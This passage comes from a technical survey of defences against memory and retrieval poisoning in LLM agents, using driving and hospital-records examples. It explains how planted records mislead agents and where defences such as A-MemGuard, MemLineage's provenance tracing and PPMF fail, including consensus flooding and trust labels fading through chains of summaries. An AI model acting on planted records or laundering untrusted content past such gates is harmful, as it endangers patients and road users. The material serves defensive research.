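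A contradiction checker could cause the same problem, since it might treat slowing down and changing lanes as incompatible answers. A vote can also discard the most useful record. If a child is at a junction, for example, four records of cars driving through would outvote one of a car stopping for a child. An agent should first check which records fit the current scene, because the number of records that support an action does not show whether it is safe.

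Voting may suit patient-record queries better if the system compares results instead of code, because two different programs can correctly find the same potassium reading. The system could use each stored case separately to write a query, run the queries with a read-only account, and compare the readings. This would still fail if most of the retrieved cases contained the same false link between two patients.

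#### A-MemGuard

A-MemGuard, a 2025 system by Wei and colleagues, applies consensus to agent memory. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), it has the agent reason separately from each retrieved memory, measures how far each line of reasoning departs from the others, and filters out memories whose reasoning doesn't match the consensus. It also stores a lesson about each detected failure, which the agent can use to revise later actions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes A-MemGuard as using disagreement between the lines of reasoning as its sign of an attack.

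Comparing the reasoning behind two actions may show why they differ, which a simple vote over actions cannot do. But the disagreement could be legitimate, as in the case of the child at the junction, and a stored lesson could then lead the agent to distrust a sound record.

Consensus also needs more than one memory. *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard for its tests and had to skip the check whenever there was only one record. The version of Agent-Driver that Xiong and colleagues tested retrieves a single best match, so this step would not protect it.

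*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records, such as MemoryGraft, but fails against FARMA, which fills the memory with consistent false reasoning until that reasoning becomes the consensus. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits A-MemGuard with stopping over 95% of attacks while reducing processing speed by about 15%. However, the survey attributes A-MemGuard to different authors and describes a check before memory updates, so its figures are weak evidence for the retrieval check described here.

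### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence may do well against an old attack only because the attack was not designed to evade it. The evidence on attackers who know about the defence differs considerably between methods.

| Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The proof covers attackers with full knowledge, up to the stated number of malicious passages |
| ReliabilityRAG | The proof allows any malicious text, provided the contradiction checker remains accurate; the main experiments used standard attacks |
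| PRA-RAG | The proof limits the embedding's movement; the main experiments used four existing attacks |
| GuardRAG | Two attacks designed around the defence succeeded for 6% and 23% of questions |
| TRIS | A paraphrasing attack succeeded for 15% of Natural Questions items with all three checks; attackers who also know the clustering model or the thresholds remain untested |
| RAGPart and RAGMask | The researchers designed a new fluent attack against the retriever, but argued on theoretical grounds that evading RAGPart would be difficult |

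### Evidence from driving and health agents

The experiments on RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, PRA-RAG, TRIS, GuardRAG, RAGPart and RAGMask concern text retrieval, question answering or biography writing. None tests whether the method prevents a needless stop or a query about the wrong patient.

Simpler filters have been tested more directly on driving and healthcare tasks, but perplexity filtering only modestly reduced AgentPoison's success against the driving agent, and only one of seven filters clearly helped against poisoned chest X-rays.

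The time these checks take is another obstacle to using them in driving. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers at least 160 metres while TRIS completes its slowest check. RobustRAG added only 0.24 seconds to a multiple-choice answer with a small model running on a data-centre processor, but a driving agent would have to repeat that work for every decision.

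## Limiting what an agent can do with retrieved content

Filters and votes fail when most of the retrieved records are planted, so an operator should assume that a false record will sometimes reach the model. The defences in this section limit the harm the agent can then do by controlling which records can justify a risky action, what the agent's software can carry out, and who or what checks an action before it takes effect.

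### How MemLineage traces a decision to its sources

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's web page and saves a summary, then uses the summary a week later to decide where to send an email. The agent wrote and signed the summary itself, so a check of its provenance that looked only at the signature would accept it. *MemLineage* (2026) also keeps track of what each memory came from:

1. The software gives each new entry a trust level, from 0 for trusted material, such as a user's request, to 3 for external material, such as a web page.
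2. When the agent writes an entry, the software lists the records then in the model's input as the entry's parents.
3. It gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly that parent influenced the entry.
4. It works out the new entry's trust level from its parents.
5. It signs the entry together with its label and parents, so that nobody can change the label unnoticed.

If c is the new entry, p is a parent, w is the weight and τ is a threshold, the rule in step 4 is:

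trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

Higher numbers mean less trust, so the least trusted influential parent sets the level. Suppose the summary has two parents, a user's request (level 0, weight 0.8) and the web page (level 3, weight 0.6). With a threshold of 0.3, both weights are high enough to count, so the summary gets level 3. If the web page's weight were 0.2, the software would ignore it and treat the summary as trusted.

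The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything in the model's input. This includes every recorded parent, but it also marks entries as untrusted when an external record had no real influence on them. A second language model can instead estimate each parent's influence, but this requires an extra call for every entry.

Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, a gate finds the memories that mention the values in the command and checks their labels. It can apply a separate rule to each value. For example, it can accept a payment's recipient from a trusted bill but not from an external note. The agent can still use the note to answer a question. If a value comes from an unauthorised source, the gate can refuse the action, ask the user, remove the untrusted memories and have the model try again, or substitute a value from a trusted source.

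### What MemLineage measured

The main tests used scripted agents and attacks, so each result shows whether the mechanism worked in one fixed scenario.

| Source of the harmful memory | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer without a registered key | Action runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| A false experience saved through a normal write path | Action runs | Action runs | Blocked |
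| The agent's own summary of external text | Action runs | Action runs | Blocked |

Tests with real models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex summarised an external document in one session and used the summary in another. It attempted the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with the defence could still be as high as 16%.

In a banking test, the researchers set up the same model to trust instructions in its tools' output, then tried six combinations of user task and attack.

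| Gate's response | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Remove untrusted text and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Substitute a trusted value and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Refusing stopped the theft but didn't get the user's bill paid. Substituting trusted values did better, but those values came from the benchmark's answers. A real bank would need an authenticated source for them, such as its invoice system.

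The gate reduced usefulness only slightly in the scripted tests. It allowed all four legitimate tasks, including two that used external documents only to answer questions. The researchers also tested 13 sensitive actions for which the model's input mixed trusted and untrusted material. A rule that blocked an action whenever any untrusted text was present blocked all 13, whereas checking each value separately allowed nine and still kept out every value the attacker had supplied.

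Writing an entry took a median of 0.21 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took 0.72 milliseconds. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers about 2 centimetres in that time. These timings exclude the second language model, which would take far longer. Generating a proof that an entry belongs to the signed log may become slow in a large store. It took 16 microseconds with 16 entries and 299 microseconds with 256, so the time grew almost in proportion to the number of entries. At that rate, a log of 23,000 entries would need about 27 milliseconds per proof.

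#### Where the tracing fails

MemLineage treats an entry as trusted if no parent's weight exceeds the threshold. An attack can therefore succeed if the software never records the external parent, or if the estimated influence is too low. Long chains of summaries make the second problem more likely. Suppose the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each new summary:

0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

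With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label disappears at the fifth summary. A lower threshold would preserve it. An operator can also refuse any sensitive action that relies on an entry with no recorded parent, but in the tests this rule blocked a legitimate email that the user had directly asked the agent to remember.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related gate, PPMF, which requires more authoritative memories for riskier actions. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects need a user-confirmed memory, while reading data needs only external support. With memories written by the 2024 model Qwen2.5-14B, unauthorised actions ran in 93.3% of artificial test cases without a defence and in none with PPMF. This result depends on the platform labelling every source and action correctly.

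Neither gate, as published, would reliably stop the wrong-patient attack. PPMF would allow the attack's query because the query only reads data. MemLineage treats users' requests as trusted, but in a shared hospital memory the attacker may be another user. A hospital could also apply the register check proposed for stored cases to each new query before it runs, but neither study tested this.

### A records agent with fewer permissions

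Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The database enforces these permissions, so they hold even if a planted record has misled the model. The next table compares three possible database accounts for an agent used by a clinician who has patient A's chart open.

| Command the agent writes | Full account | Read-only account | Read-only account limited to patient A |
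|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A's records | Deletes them | Refused | Refused |
| Read B's potassium result | Returns B's result | Returns B's result | Returns nothing |
| Read A's result from two years ago | Returns it | Returns it | Returns it |
| Count all patients with low potassium | Correct count | Correct count | 0 or 1 |

The read-only account prevents the deletion, but the agent can still return the wrong patient's result. Prescribing for patient A based on patient B's potassium level may cause more harm than a deletion that staff notice and reverse from a backup.

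Limiting the account to one patient also blocks the query for B's result. This limit cannot detect when the agent presents an old result as current, because both results belong to patient A. It also causes the last question, which is about a group, to return a wrong answer without an error message. The system would need a different account for such questions, preferably one that returns only totals.

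*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (2026) explains why a United States safety guide no longer advises limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time. A randomised trial and several other studies found that the limit did not reduce wrong-patient errors, and clinicians worked around it, for example by using a colleague's login. An agent's permissions should therefore change to match when the clinician legitimately switches patients.

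### XMind decides before it consults past episodes

A gate can refuse to send an email, but a moving car always has to do something. *XMind* (November 2026) takes a different approach in which the driving agent makes a decision before it sees any past episode. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads the last three descriptions of the traffic and chooses to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on.
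2. If a nearby vehicle poses enough risk, the system searches its memory for the most similar past event of the same type, with the main danger in the same direction.
3. If the memory's preferred action matches the first choice, or the search finds nothing, the agent keeps that choice.
4. If they differ, the model receives the stored evidence along with the current traffic and decides again.

The memory holds simulated results for several actions, much like the replay check proposed earlier for experience records. For each critical moment, XMind tries every available action under four versions of the surrounding traffic, with two ways of driving on afterwards. An action counts as recoverable if at least one way of driving on avoids a crash in every version. It counts as dangerous if a crash is unavoidable in at least half of them. Among the recoverable actions, the system prefers the one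 with the highest score:

score = progress − 0.5 × risk

Progress is the distance covered relative to a reference distance, and risk runs from 0 to 1. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Action | Versions with an unavoidable crash | Class | Progress | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0 of 4 | Recoverable | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Move right | 0 of 4 | Recoverable | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
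| Carry on | 1 of 4 | Uncertain | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Speed up | 3 of 4 | Dangerous | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

Following the memory would mean moving right, although slowing down carries less risk. So even an accurate record can lead a cautious agent to take a riskier action.

#### Results

The researchers tested XMind in HighwayEnv with GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, and compared it with earlier agents that also use memory.

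| Drives completed without a collision | DiLu | RESPOND | XMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, lighter traffic | 70.0% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Five lanes, lighter traffic | 73.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Five lanes, denser traffic | 46.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

*XMind* describes 90 drives per setting, but every success rate in this comparison is a multiple of 1/30. If each figure comes from 30 drives, XMind succeeded on two more drives per setting than RESPOND. XMind also used about three times as many input tokens as RESPOND.

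In a separate test in the denser traffic, the agent completed 50.0% of drives with no memory, 66.7% with memory of only the recent traffic, and 83.3% with the full system. It completed 78.9% when the model wrote its own lessons without simulating the alternatives. The study does not compare XMind with a version that reads past episodes before its first decision, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from deciding first.

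The researchers also tested the agent's choices on recorded dangerous events. When the agent used past episodes, its average peak risk was 3.64% lower than the human driver's on one dataset and 9.12% lower on another. Without them, it was 1.68% and 7.43% lower. On a third, more extreme set, using past episodes made the agent's choices slightly riskier. They led it to change lanes twice and, in another case, to carry on instead of slowing down.

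#### XMind and planted records

*XMind* reports no test against poisoning. Its design would probably prevent a planted record from causing a needless stop when no nearby vehicle poses a risk, because the system doesn't search its past episodes in that case. The protection is weaker in dangerous traffic. The system retrieves only one event, so a planted record would appear without a genuine one to contradict it, and if the false record disagrees with the system's first choice, the system automatically considers it again.

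In one example from the study, the agent first chose to slow down behind a dangerous vehicle. It moved right instead after retrieving an event in which moving right had avoided a crash in all four simulations and every other action had failed. If an attacker had invented those simulation results, the agent would have had the same reason to change its action. To guard against this, the system could simulate both actions again from the present scene before carrying one out.

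### A driving planner behind an independent collision check

A separate safety layer can check the final plan regardless of what led the model to choose it. To be independent, the layer must use its own sensor data and software and have no access to the experience memory. Agent-Driver's collision check is not independent because it uses the same map as the planner.

Suppose a planted record leads the planner to accelerate towards a stationary lorry. The safety layer detects the lorry, calculates that the car could not stop in time and brakes. If the record instead leads the planner to stop suddenly on a clear road, the safety layer allows it because there is no obstacle in the car's path.

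The danger is from the car behind. In this example, both cars travel at 25 metres per second, and the driver behind takes one second to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

| Braking by the car in front | Distance it takes to stop | Gap needed behind it to avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 8 metres per second squared | 39 metres | 38 metres |
| 2 metres per second squared | 156 metres | 1.5 metres |

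A driver following one second behind has a gap of 25 metres, which is too short for the hard stop but ample for the gentle one. The safety layer could therefore limit braking to 2 metres per second squared unless a sensor currently detects a hazard. A hazard that appears only in a retrieved record would not lift the limit. The gentle stop takes 12.5 seconds, which gives the planner several chances to detect that the road is clear.

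This limit could block hard braking for a real hazard that the layer's own sensors miss. The layer could reduce that risk by also allowing hard braking when the main system's sensors detect something, but an attacker who had corrupted the main system's perception tools could then cause the needless stop again. The studies of memory poisoning in driving agents did not test such a limit.

### What a clinician needs to see

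A person can also check an action before it takes effect. If the agent asks a clinician to confirm a potassium result reported under patient A's name, the clinician can judge only whether the number is plausible. To catch a wrong source, the clinician needs to see information that the planted record could not have changed.

| What the screen shows | Error it could reveal | Where the software should get it |
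|---|---|---|
| Name, birth date and photograph of the patient whose data the query read | Wrong patient | The identity register, using the number in the executed query |
| Date of the test and the visit it belongs to | Old result presented as new | The database row |
| The original passage and its current status | Altered, outdated or retracted advice | The publisher's current copy |
| The past case the agent imitated and who created it | Unsuitable or planted example | The signed record of its origin |

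The last column matters most. If the software looks up the photograph using the number in the clinician's question, it will show A's face beside B's result and make the error more convincing.

Photographs seem to help prevent ordinary mix-ups. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (2020) cites an estimate that clinicians in the United States place about 600,000 orders a year for the wrong patient, though more than 99.9% of orders are for the right one. In its study of 2.56 million orders, wrong-patient errors were significantly less common when the record displayed a photograph. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) examined orders that clinicians in a children's hospital system withdrew and then placed for another patient. A photograph was associated with 40% lower odds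 of such a correction. Both studies were observational, and neither involved an AI agent.

Dates and links to source notes address other errors, though a link helps only if the clinician opens it. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026) found summaries that attributed old test results to the current visit, and recommended attaching times and links to the original notes. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), a pilot study, found that physicians who relied on summaries with links to source documents often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy.

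### How often people catch errors

People catch many errors when they already know what the text should say. *For the record* (2026), a review of speech-recognition tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions are harder to spot than wrong statements. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in.

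Reviewers do much worse when they can check an AI's judgement only by working it out for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

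Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult advice from GPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only those three cases, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. Because the errors were planted, the result depends more on how physicians respond to wrong advice than on the age of the model.

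A specific warning helped in a later trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in half the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average judgement of three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Such ratings suit medical reasoning that the three models handle well, but they don't suit claims about a patient's identity.

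In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), clinicians who used AI to draft clinical documents reported verifying about 70% of the content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. The survey could not determine whether clinicians concentrated on the riskiest passages.

Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. So a hospital should make sources quick to check and require staff to confirm only actions that could cause serious harm. Staff who have to approve every routine query will soon do so without looking.

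### Why a driver or remote operator has less time

A clinician can usually take a minute to open the original test result. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 25 metres per second has slowed to 17 after one second and stopped after about three. In that time, the driver has to notice the braking, check that the road is clear and override the car. A driver who was not paying attention may need most of those three seconds to understand what is happening.

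For a remote operator, the video and control signals add further delay. If these delays total half a second, the braking car travels another 11.5 metres before a command based on the operator's view can take effect. The operator may also be supervising several vehicles, and a camera image may not show how close the traffic behind is.

A driver can see through the windscreen that the road is clear, whereas a clinician may be unable to tell that a potassium result belongs to another patient without opening the chart. But the car can't wait for human approval before every hard stop, because in a real emergency the delay could kill a pedestrian. Approval is more practical when nothing is moving, for example when an engineer reviews new driving records before a fleet receives them, or when a remote operator decides whether a stopped car may continue.
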